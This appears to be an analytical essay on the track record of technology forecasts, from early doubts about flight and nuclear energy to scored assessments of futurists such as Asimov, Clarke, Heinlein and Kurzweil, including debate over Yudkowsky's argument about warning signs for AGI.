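Newcomb was less dismissive of atomic energy. In the same essay in which he ruled out the aeroplane, he wrote that a few specks of a newly isolated substance (radium) held enough power to start a railway train, and that only a bold prophet would set limits to what physics might find next.

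H. G. Wells based his 1914 novel *The World Set Free* partly on a popular book about radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy. In the novel, a scientist learns how to release atomic energy in 1933, and industry begins using atomic engines in 1953. A world war follows, in which aviators drop "atomic bombs" on cities. The bombs go on exploding for weeks because Wells did not know how a real one would work and imagined radioactive decay speeded up.

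The best-known denial that atoms could be a useful source of power came from Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, in a speech at Leicester on 11 September 1933. According to the London *Times* report quoted by Today in Science History, he said in essence that anyone expecting power from "the transformation of these atoms is talking moonshine", and he called the energy "a very poor kind of thing". *Nature*, as quoted by the physics blog Backreaction (2011), has "the merest moonshine". *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cabled summary in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reports him as saying that experiments had disposed of the hope of releasing "the mighty energy of nature", but does not identify the experiments.

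Rutherford was referring to the experiments of his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, who had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons in 1932. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, nearly 70 times the energy of a proton accelerated through 250,000 volts. But at that voltage only about one proton in a billion split a nucleus, so the beam used about 15 million times as much energy as it released. Backreaction compares the scheme to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN. Rutherford's description of atomic power as "moonshine" was fair for proton beams.

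Rutherford may not have believed the broader version either. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford took the possibility more seriously than his remark suggests. Rutherford also reportedly advised Maurice Hankey, a senior British defence official, in private to keep an eye on the subject.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read the *Times* report in London and was annoyed by it. By his later account, he was crossing a street that month when he thought of a way around the problem. Neutrons, which Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could release four, and the reaction would spread by itself.

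An uncontrolled nuclear chain reaction grows exponentially. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms. If the reaction starts with one nucleus and the number of fissions doubles at each step, nearly all the atoms split within 81 steps. With fast neutrons, each step takes around a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole sequence takes less than a millionth of a second.

Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in the spring of 1934. He later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he had read Wells and knew the reaction could be used to make bombs. He also sent pages of Wells's novel to the founder of Britain's General Electric Company, with a letter in which he called it all "moonshine" but suggested that the writers might prove better forecasters than the scientists.

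Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, partly because of an error in the published atomic masses, and later indium. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and split it without realizing it. When the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, physicists paid no attention. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty that there was no longer any point in maintaining the patent. That week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element a little over half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had exposed to neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the nucleus had split, and Szilard soon cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

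Early in 1939 the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi, by then in New York, about a chain reaction in uranium. Fermi called it a "remote possibility". Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if people may die of it. The story comes from the reminiscences of Szilard, who agreed with Rabi, so the exact words may not be reliable. In March, Szilard and Walter Zinn at Columbia University detected the extra neutrons, about two for each split nucleus, as did groups in Paris and Fermi's team.

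Frisch had moved to Birmingham, where he wrote a review article explaining why a bomb was not practical. He and Rudolf Peierls then calculated the critical mass of pure uranium-235 rather than natural uranium, which nobody seems to have done properly before. In their memorandum of March 1940, they estimated that about 600 grams would sustain an explosive chain reaction. They expected a five-kilogram bomb to equal several thousand tons of dynamite and wind to spread its lethal radiation. They warned that such a weapon could hardly avoid killing large numbers of civilians, and concluded that the only effective answer was the threat of using one in return. The true critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, so their estimate was about eighty times too low. British officials took the memorandum seriously partly because the estimated mass was so small.

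Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction on 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, at a power of half a watt. This was nine years after Rutherford's "moonshine" speech and less than four years after Fermi had put the chance of a chain reaction at ten percent.

### Possibility, timing and consequences

| Forecast | Is it possible? | When? | What will it do? |
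| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Right | About 48 years too late | No forecast |
| Newcomb, 1901–1903 | Wrong for known materials | No date | Too little: carries one person at most |
| *Times* editorial, 1903 | Right, grudgingly | Too late by a million years or more | No forecast |
| Chanute, 1904 | Already achieved | No date | Too little: no commercial use |
| Wells, 1914 | Right | Industrial power in 1953; a reactor first made electricity in 1951 | Right about bombs, wrong about how they explode |
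| Rutherford, 1933 | Right about proton beams, too sweeping otherwise | No date | No forecast |
| Szilard, 1933–1934 | Right | No date | Right about both power and bombs |
| Fermi, early 1939 | Gave it 10% | No date | No forecast |
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Right | No date | Right about blast, radiation and deterrence |

The forecasts are worst on timing, and some give no dates at all. The only good set of dates comes from Wells, a novelist who had to pick some year for his plot. The consequences of a technology were sometimes easier to foresee than whether it was possible. Anyone who assumes that Wells's bomb could be built can work out what it would do to a city, but Rutherford, who understood nuclei far better than Wells did, had no reason to assume that. Chanute, by contrast, had seen the Wrights glide and accepted that they had flown, but still could not imagine an airline.

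Most of the mistaken forecasts predicted too little progress or predicted it too late, as the evolutionary argument implies. The exception is the estimate of the critical mass, which came from a calculation with poor data rather than from intuition.

### Nerve and imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided errors of this kind into two types in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), a book that also contains dated predictions of his own. In a *failure of nerve*, a forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept where they lead. In a *failure of imagination*, he reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for vital ones still undiscovered. Clarke used Newcomb as his example of a failure of nerve and classed Rutherford's error as a failure of imagination.

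Rutherford fits well enough, though the neutron was already known when he spoke, so he lacked only half of what he needed. Newcomb is harder to classify. He knew about Langley's model and argued that it didn't matter, which is a failure of nerve. But nobody in 1901 had all the relevant facts about wings, because the published lift tables were wrong and the Wrights had to replace them before they could fly.

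Fermi made neither mistake. He allowed for not knowing how many neutrons a split nucleus gives off, estimated the chance of a chain reaction at ten percent, and then measured the neutrons. If ten percent was a reasonable estimate in January 1939, the later success of the chain reaction doesn't make it an error, because events with a ten percent chance happen about one time in ten. He and Szilard disagreed mostly about how to act on such an estimate. Fermi thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions.

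The two failures have different remedies. More careful arithmetic could correct Newcomb's overconfidence in a law that covers only copies of one design. Someone worried about failures of imagination can only leave some probability for surprises, because arithmetic can't reveal a fact that nobody has found. Newcomb himself did this when he wrote that twentieth-century progress would follow lines no one could anticipate.

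### Popper's argument against predicting discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper tried to prove something close to Newcomb's remark. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow, and that nobody can therefore predict the future course of history. The argument depends mainly on the second claim. As he put it, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery and the grounds for it would know it today.

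Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age example. Someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person answers by describing the rim, the spokes and the hub, and so has already invented the wheel, which means its invention can no longer be predicted.

Popper's argument is hard to fault for a discovery predicted in full, but Szilard's case shows how much a person can predict short of that. In 1934 he could say what the discovery would have to be (an element that gives off more neutrons than it takes in), how the reaction would grow, why it would need a minimum quantity of material, and what people could use it for. He couldn't name the element, and he spent four years looking at the wrong ones. On Popper's argument, he couldn't have named uranium with good reason without discovering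 fission himself. But the element's name was the part of the prediction that mattered least to a government deciding whether to worry.

A forecaster can describe a discovery by what it will do without knowing how it works, but nothing may fit the description. Szilard had no guarantee that any element met his condition, and in December 1938 he knew of none that did. Newcomb's wish for a way to repel gravity also described a discovery by its effect, and no one has found such a way.

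Popper wrote that his argument leaves room for predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. It also does not rule out extrapolating a measured quantity, such as the cost of a unit of electricity, since this does not require knowing which improvements will reduce it next. The argument applies much less to the aeroplane, because people had been describing it for centuries and the remaining unknowns were measurements.

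### Whether anything warns of a breakthrough

When experts disagree, as Szilard and Fermi did, other people might reasonably want to wait for a sign of whom to believe. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that no such sign will come. The essay is about AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, but much of its evidence comes from flight and nuclear energy.

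Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of those sitting alone reported the smoke. Only one in ten reported it when two other people in the room, who were working for the experimenters, ignored it. Yudkowsky interprets this to mean that smoke is evidence of a fire but does not make leaving socially safe. A fire alarm does, because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too.

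In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that key technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to the people building them. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was ninety percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky says the signs are obvious in hindsight, but people at the time did not know which events were signs. He concludes that anyone who waits to worry about artificial general intelligence until experts agree it is near will start too late.

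Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubts that embarrassment explains as much as he thinks, in the smoke experiment or elsewhere, and points out that actual fire alarms don't work very well, because people hear them and carry on with what they were doing. Groups also act on some dangers without any single signal, as evidence and discussion build up. She thinks the pressures that keep a group from acting vary in strength and that people can deliberately reduce them, so the lack of one decisive alarm matters less than it seems to.

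The dispute between Yudkowsky and Grace depends on how much agreement is needed before people can act. The flights of December 1903 support Yudkowsky's view, because even they did not convince the public for about five years. Fission supports Grace's. News of it reached the United States in January 1939, and by the end of April physicists in the United States, Britain and Germany had approached their governments about it. They did not agree that a bomb was possible, but the evidence was enough to start work. Szilard had been acting alone since 1934 on much less evidence.

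Yudkowsky's two quotations are also weaker evidence than he suggests. Wilbur's comes from a self-deprecating story he told in a speech seven years later, and describes his mood after a bad summer. Fermi's "ninety percent" is inferred from his ten percent estimate of the opposite outcome, which he revised within weeks as the measurements came in. The quotations show that insiders can be doubtful shortly before they succeed, but not how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them only from cases in which the breakthrough happened.

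### Which forecasts people remember

Newcomb soon became a cautionary tale. Within about eight years, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted his "no possible combination" sentence to introduce a long-distance flight. Collections of bad predictions have included the sentence ever since. They don't mention that the 1901 article also rightly ridicules a congressionally funded expedition to Texas to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky.

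Favourable forecasts are forgotten too. Another article, *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, defended Langley against the newspapers and praised his attempt a few weeks before the Wrights flew. It is much less famous than the editorial about ten million years.

Rutherford's remark about nuclear energy is better known than the hype he was answering. When Cockcroft and Walton split the atom, the newspaper *Reynolds's* announced that it might multiply the electrical power available to mankind 160 times, according to New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest*. Later promises came from people with better credentials. The United States spent fifteen years and about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered aircraft. One bomber carried a working reactor on 47 test flights, but the reactor never powered the engines, largely because the shielding needed to protect a crew is so heavy.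 President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961 and called the prospect of a useful aircraft "still very remote".

Some physicists were too optimistic about fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but seventy years later no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid. In January 1958 Cockcroft, whose proton beam Rutherford had been discussing, said he was ninety percent certain that a British machine called ZETA had achieved fusion in hot gas. He had to withdraw the claim by May. Fermi had made the opposite error when he was ninety percent sure that something would not work and it did. Of the two estimates, only Fermi's regularly appears in arguments about foresight.

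People do remember some failed promises. Lists of bad predictions often include a manufacturer's claim from 1955 that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners were about ten years away. But these lists leave out predictions that turned out to be sensible. Suppose that experts dismiss 200 proposed inventions and ten of them later work. A book of famous errors will contain only the ten wrong dismissals, although the experts were right 95% of the time. Readers can learn from the book whether someone had denied a breakthrough before it came. To judge an expert's dismissal today, they need to know how often dismissed inventions later work.

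The same effect works in Wells's favor. In 1901, the year of Newcomb's article, he published a novel about a metal that blocks gravity. He also wrote about a time machine and an invisible man. He looks like a prophet if only the atomic bomb is counted, but his work as a whole is that of an inventive novelist with a few remarkable hits.

To sample forecasts fairly, a researcher would have to choose them before anyone looks at the results. The researcher could take every statement about future machines in, say, ten years of one engineering journal, including the dull ones, and record whether each concerns possibility, timing or consequences. The sample would need forecasts that something would happen and forecasts that it wouldn't, and it would have to cover inventions that never arrived as well as those that did. People who don't know who made each forecast should judge whether it came true,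 using rules written beforehand, and they would have to count the vague and still undecided ones. The researcher would also need to compare the scores with a baseline, such as a no-change forecast or the share of similar proposals that usually succeed. Someone who published dozens of predictions with dates in one book has done part of this work, because the failures remain in print next to the successes.

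## How futurists' long-range predictions scored

Several people have counted how many of the published predictions of well-known futurists came true. Their results range from 3% to 100% correct. The results for Kurzweil alone range from 7% to 94%, so much of the spread must come from how people score the predictions.

### Turning a sentence into a score

A scorer has to decide which statements count as predictions, and scorers can disagree even about a short text. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, used the language model GPT-4o to list the predictions in a newspaper article by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, and the number varied between 6 and 17 from one run to the next. People also divide texts differently. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that most local roads would still be ordinary. A scorer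 who treats this as one prediction records a failure, while one who splits it in two records a failure and a success, for a score of 50%.

A prediction's wording can be a bigger problem. Robert Heinlein, another science-fiction writer, wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb Research, a consultancy that scored hundreds of such statements in 2022, marked this one wrong, but a reader objected that Sputnik was launched only eight years later.

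| What "space travel" might mean | What happened by 1999 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine reaches orbit | Sputnik, 1957 | Right |
| A person reaches orbit | Yuri Gagarin, 1961 | Right |
| Ordinary people visit the Moon | Nobody did | Wrong |

A member of Arb's team defended the verdict by citing the surrounding passage, in which a married couple discuss an invitation from their Aunt Jane, who lives on the Moon. The reader found the book and agreed that the context suggested mass travel, but said Heinlein could still have claimed the literal meaning.

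The same reader disputed two more verdicts on Heinlein's article. Arb had scored his statement that interplanetary travel is "yours when you pay for it" as a failed prediction of commercial trips. The reader thought, arguably correctly, that it meant the technology would be ready for anyone willing to fund it. Arb had also given Heinlein credit for predicting that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, partly because autopilots exist, but agreed to downgrade that verdict to ambiguous. Each such change moves Heinlein's overall score by less than two percentage points. But Arb counted only one success among his 17 most difficult predictions, so changing one failure there to a success would double his score on them.

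Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) mentions a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. The two sources researchers found for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

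A percentage of correct predictions also means little unless we know how difficult the predictions were. Heinlein, for example, correctly predicted that nobody would travel through time, which was easy to get right. Arb graded the difficulty of each statement from 1, for something people generally knew already, through 3, for speculation in line with current trends, to 5, for a prediction with no trend behind it. But the graders knew how the predictions had turned out, and the label for the top grade begins with "prescient", a word people rarely use for a failed prediction, so the grades may partly reflect accuracy.

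### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Arb did this work for Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, who had argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in history. People often replied that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky tested that claim by looking at people who thought seriously about the future but weren't famous for being right about it. He looked up the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein, and asked Arb to score only the predictions in their non-fiction.

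Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction the three had published, and finished in about eight weeks. The table gives the share of predictions that were correct, counting only those that looked at least 30 years ahead and had a clear outcome. The figures for economic and cultural effects come from subtracting the technical predictions from the total.

| Writer | All | What technology could do | Its economic and cultural effects | Difficult (grade 4 or 5) |
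| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

All three writers were better at predicting what machines would be able to do than how machines would affect business or daily life. Together they got 51% of their predictions about capabilities right and 35% of those about effects. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small.

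Counting ambiguous cases and near misses differently could change these figures a good deal. Asimov's 44% would fall to 35% if his 14 such predictions counted as misses, and rise to 56% if they counted as hits.

Asimov and Clarke scored higher on difficult predictions than on the whole set, even though harder predictions should fail more often. Hindsight may have led the graders to rate predictions that came true as more difficult. But the graders didn't reserve the difficult group for successes, since they put 16 of Heinlein's failures in it.

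Some of the successes are impressive under any scoring method. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in preparation, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. That year Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were. The failures include Asimov's ground vehicles that float a foot or two above the road and Clarke's fusion-powered factories that extract metals from the sea. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that people would still be looking for a cure, which guaranteed that one of the two predictions would be correct.

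The study is much weaker on timing. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 predictions by the three writers were technical, difficult and clearly dated. Of the 18 with a clear outcome, 11 were correct.

Karnofsky concludes that the three were collectively "mediocre" but not "hopeless" or "clueless". He finds Asimov impressive and Heinlein bad, with Clarke in between. He admits that he has no numerical benchmark and that others could read the same list differently. He thinks his argument about AI would be worth taking seriously even if it were no more likely to be right than Heinlein's predictions. The record is evidence against the claim that long-range prediction is impossible, but the predictions were wrong at least as often as they were right.

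The choice of writers may also make the result look better than it should. Karnofsky did not look for good forecasters, but readers decide over decades which science-fiction writers become classics, and those whose imagined futures soon looked silly may have had less chance of joining the Big Three.

### Luu's harsher count

Later in 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu published a much less favourable study. He took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones to avoid picking people who suited his conclusion. He couldn't score many of them. Alvin Toffler's and John Naisbitt's predictions were mostly too vague, and most of Jacque Fresco's and Gerard O'Neill's were about times still in the future. Luu then added some people whose predictions he thought had turned out well.

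| Forecaster | How Luu chose him | Correct | What Luu thinks he relied on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Wikipedia's list | 3% | Faith in quantum physics, computers and biotechnology |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | Wikipedia's list | 7% | Exponential growth in almost everything |
| Patrick Dixon, business futurist | Wikipedia's list | 10% | Extending trends, with less exaggeration than most |
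| Steve Yegge, programmer | Memory | 50% | Deep knowledge of his field |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Memory | 100% | Betting against other people's bad predictions |

Luu concludes that the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject and didn't examine their past mistakes, while the good ones knew a subject thoroughly and learned from their errors. He says he came to this view before reading other evaluations of forecasting methods. He also says it largely agrees with the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that accurate forecasters dig into the details of each question.

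Luu admits that he picked the successful group from memory, which favours people whose predictions came true, so the comparison is weaker than it looks from the scores. The futurists' low scores don't have this problem, so his study is better evidence that relying on big ideas leads to poor predictions than that expertise prevents them.

Caplan's perfect record shows how much a forecaster's score depends on the difficulty of the predictions. Betting that dramatic events won't happen is usually close to forecasting no change, which is often right but gives little guidance about new technology.

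### Kurzweil's many scores

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* lists predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. In an early self-assessment, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions for 2009 and judged 89 "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% together. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil 2010), he counted 147 predictions in the same book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His often repeated figure of 86% combines the first two categories.

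Kurzweil mostly uses "essentially correct" for predictions that came true late. He argues that he made predictions for decades rather than single years, and that his critics had expected some of the developments he predicted to take centuries or never happen. His example is a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. If a computer passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil thinks people should still call his vision essentially correct.

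Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. In his defence he cites an IBM machine of that speed due in 2012, which by his account would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer in late 2010. Pointing to a later machine is a fair defence of a forecast about whether something is possible, but a poor defence of one about pace, because a few years make a large difference on an exponential curve.

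But lateness accounts for only 12 of the 127 successes. Kurzweil differs more from other scorers in what he accepts as a success. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marks this correct because people clip iPods to their shirts and carry phones in jackets with many pockets. He predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counts cameras and music players as portable computers. For a prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, he counts the processors in a phone, a headset, a printer and the other machines on and around a desk.

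The most thorough outside check is *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). The mathematician Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Other volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, did a separate assessment. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* summarizes the results.

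| Who scored | Predictions for | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 2% (another 12% "partially correct") |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% |

Luu's 7% comes from a different list, on Wikipedia, which one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited to support the 86%. Luu also objected to Karnofsky's lenient view of Kurzweil, which relied on Armstrong's two assessments. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* responds to this objection, and its author would judge track records "pretty differently". Part of the disagreement is over how much credit to give predictions rated "weakly true", which make up half of the 24% in the 2019 assessment.

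Armstrong's volunteers may also have made mistakes, as readers of his results suggested. Someone who had never heard of glasses that project images onto the retina might mark them as non-existent, although companies were selling them. This kind of mistake matters less for predictions that a device would be *common*, because a device that a well-informed adult has never seen probably isn't.

The scores also don't reflect how difficult each prediction was. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told the volunteers not to consider how specific or trivial a statement was, so "People will breath oxygen" would count as true. The highest-rated prediction for 2019 was that an underclass would continue to exist. The five statements that every assessor marked false were all about virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images realistic enough to make people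 think the caller was in the room.

Armstrong still calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who is very bad at assessing himself, and says that getting even 30% right is much better than chance. That seems plausible, but nobody can calculate how likely a random statement about future computers is to come true. Kurzweil also made a nearly exact prediction about AI in the 1980s, when he said a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

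Kurzweil's worst predictions came from assuming that growth would speed up in areas where it hadn't. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would rise as they aged. Luu points out that the actual annual gain at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil expected the gain to exceed one year per year around 2029, about thirteen years away instead of ten.

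### Expert panels and professional forecasts

Kurzweil worked alone, but a group of specialists might correct one another's enthusiasm. In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a long-range study based on this idea. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire separately, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in person. The experts then see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons and revise their own, over several rounds.

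The panel gave its answers as ranges of dates, predicting reliable weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 and a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser uses both predictions to show why old forecasts are hard to score. A weather forecast can be reliable for tomorrow but useless for next week. If the second prediction refers to something like the Internet, the decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. He adds that, as far as he can tell, the people who ran even the most prominent long-range studies never went back to check their forecasts.

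In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002, and Karnofsky gives the result as about 45% accurate. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, a far higher share than for the rest.

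*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) also examines Albright's review. Muehlhauser interprets "very likely" as 90% to 95% confidence and concludes that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. Such overconfidence worsens a forecaster's Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to every item on a list and sees 45% of them happen scores 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knows nothing about technology would get by saying 50% every time.

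Karnofsky replies that this criticism confuses poor calibration with poor ideas. Kahn and Wiener may have misjudged how sure they could be and still have had interesting ideas with a reasonable chance of coming true. He is right that the two failings are separate, but the people who commission such reports use the stated confidence to decide what to prepare for.

Carie Mullins, Shannon Fye and their co-authors collected forecasts from many published documents and compared them with what happened. In 2013 they reported statistical evidence that long-term forecasts did worse than random guessing. This can happen if experts consistently expect inventions ten years too early, because all their dates will miss, while dates picked blindly from a wide range will sometimes hit. But the result depends on how the researchers define a random guess, and Muehlhauser doesn't find their definition convincing.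 He paid for a follow-up study by Mullins in 2018 that focused on long-range forecasts, and found its results hard to learn from too.

Some of the forecasts for 2000 in the 2018 collection are precise enough to check. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million, and the actual figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast put world population at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.1 billion. In a 1967 forecast, installed power in the European Economic Community grew from a planned 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is so low that it must refer to nuclear power. The six countries then in the Community had roughly 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000. All three forecasts were too high, but the first two, for quantities with long, steady records, were off by less than 5%, while the third, for a new industry, was about four times too high.

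Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti got more encouraging results in 2018, when they assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They judged the forecasts to be quite accurate overall, and more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those meant to have a physical effect. This agrees with Albright's finding about computers and communications. Military planners have some influence over which technologies receive funding, so a forecast in this field may partly describe existing plans.

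Karnofsky reports overall accuracy of 76% and 37% for two of the studies that Muehlhauser cites. He warns that such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how challenging the predictions were. Naming an unknown invention is harder than extending a reliable trend. Muehlhauser would like to compare each forecast with a baseline from the same time, such as a straight-line projection or a poll of educated people, but these comparisons are rarely available for old forecasts.

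Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists for the probabilities of outcomes 1 to 25 years ahead. Each question had a fixed set of answers, such as whether a state's borders would stay the same, expand or contract. Random guesses would be right a third of the time on that question, which gives an exact baseline for judging accuracy. Almost none of the 10-year forecasts had come due by 2005. Accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years out, though Muehlhauser found that the fall was smaller than people often suggest.

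A 2023 paper by Tetlock and co-authors covers the longer forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997 about periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, so some knowledge remains useful for decades, but they did no better at predicting border changes. However, the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, for which a forecast of no change is hard to beat, and they didn't ask when anything would be invented. Tetlock's later tournaments, which made superforecasters famous, mostly concerned events one to six months away, so they provide little evidence about long-range predictions.

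### Too much, too soon

In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser concludes from years of reading old predictions that educated opinion at any given time almost always massively underestimates what will become feasible. He considers futurists much better at judging feasibility, as long as they respect known physics, but says they often expect things too early and are bad at foreseeing the social consequences or which products will sell. He calls these conclusions impressions because nobody had done a systematic survey.

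Arb's figures support the point about consequences, because all three writers did worse on economic and cultural effects than on technical capability. The evidence on timing is less systematic, because a hit rate doesn't show the direction of the errors. A prediction that was false in 2019 may come true in 2025 or never. To find out, Armstrong's readers proposed scoring Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 again in later years. Most of them should be true by 2029 if he is simply ten years early, or by 2039 if he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does.

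Still, most of the identifiable errors overestimated change. By Kurzweil's own account, his "essentially correct" predictions came true late, and his predictions for twenty years ahead were less accurate than those for ten. His forecasts overestimated change more as the horizon lengthened, although he has argued that people expect too much in the short run and too little in the long run. Scientific American's review of Asimov's predictions for 2014 concludes that almost every new technology takes longer to arrive than science-fiction writers imagine. It gives desert solar power stations as an example and attributes the delay to economic and political obstacles.

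The errors also depend on the field. Futurists of the 1950s and 1960s expected too much of rockets, nuclear power and new kinds of transport, but did well on communications and computers. Aircraft had been getting faster for half a century when they wrote, but airliners stopped getting faster soon afterwards, apart from Concorde and its Soviet rival. Anyone who extended the trend predicted speeds that were too high, because progress had followed an S-curve and was about to level off. Extending the trend worked for computing, which kept improving exponentially. Luu says Toffler tended to declare a trend important just when it was about to stop.

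A simple evolved tendency to underestimate change doesn't predict this pattern, because futurists would have that tendency too. Kurzweil himself is an exception to his "intuitive linear view," though it may describe most people. Either some people can learn to override the intuition, which counts against the argument's third premise, or some never had it.

A defender of the argument can answer that futurists are unusual. People who expect the next fifty years to resemble the last seldom write books about the future, and publishers have little reason to print such books. The overestimates could then reflect who becomes a futurist, while the general public still underestimates change. Muehlhauser's remark about educated opinion fits this answer, as do the newspapers and professors who dismissed the aeroplane. But a defender who gives this answer can no longer claim that all humans share the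 error.

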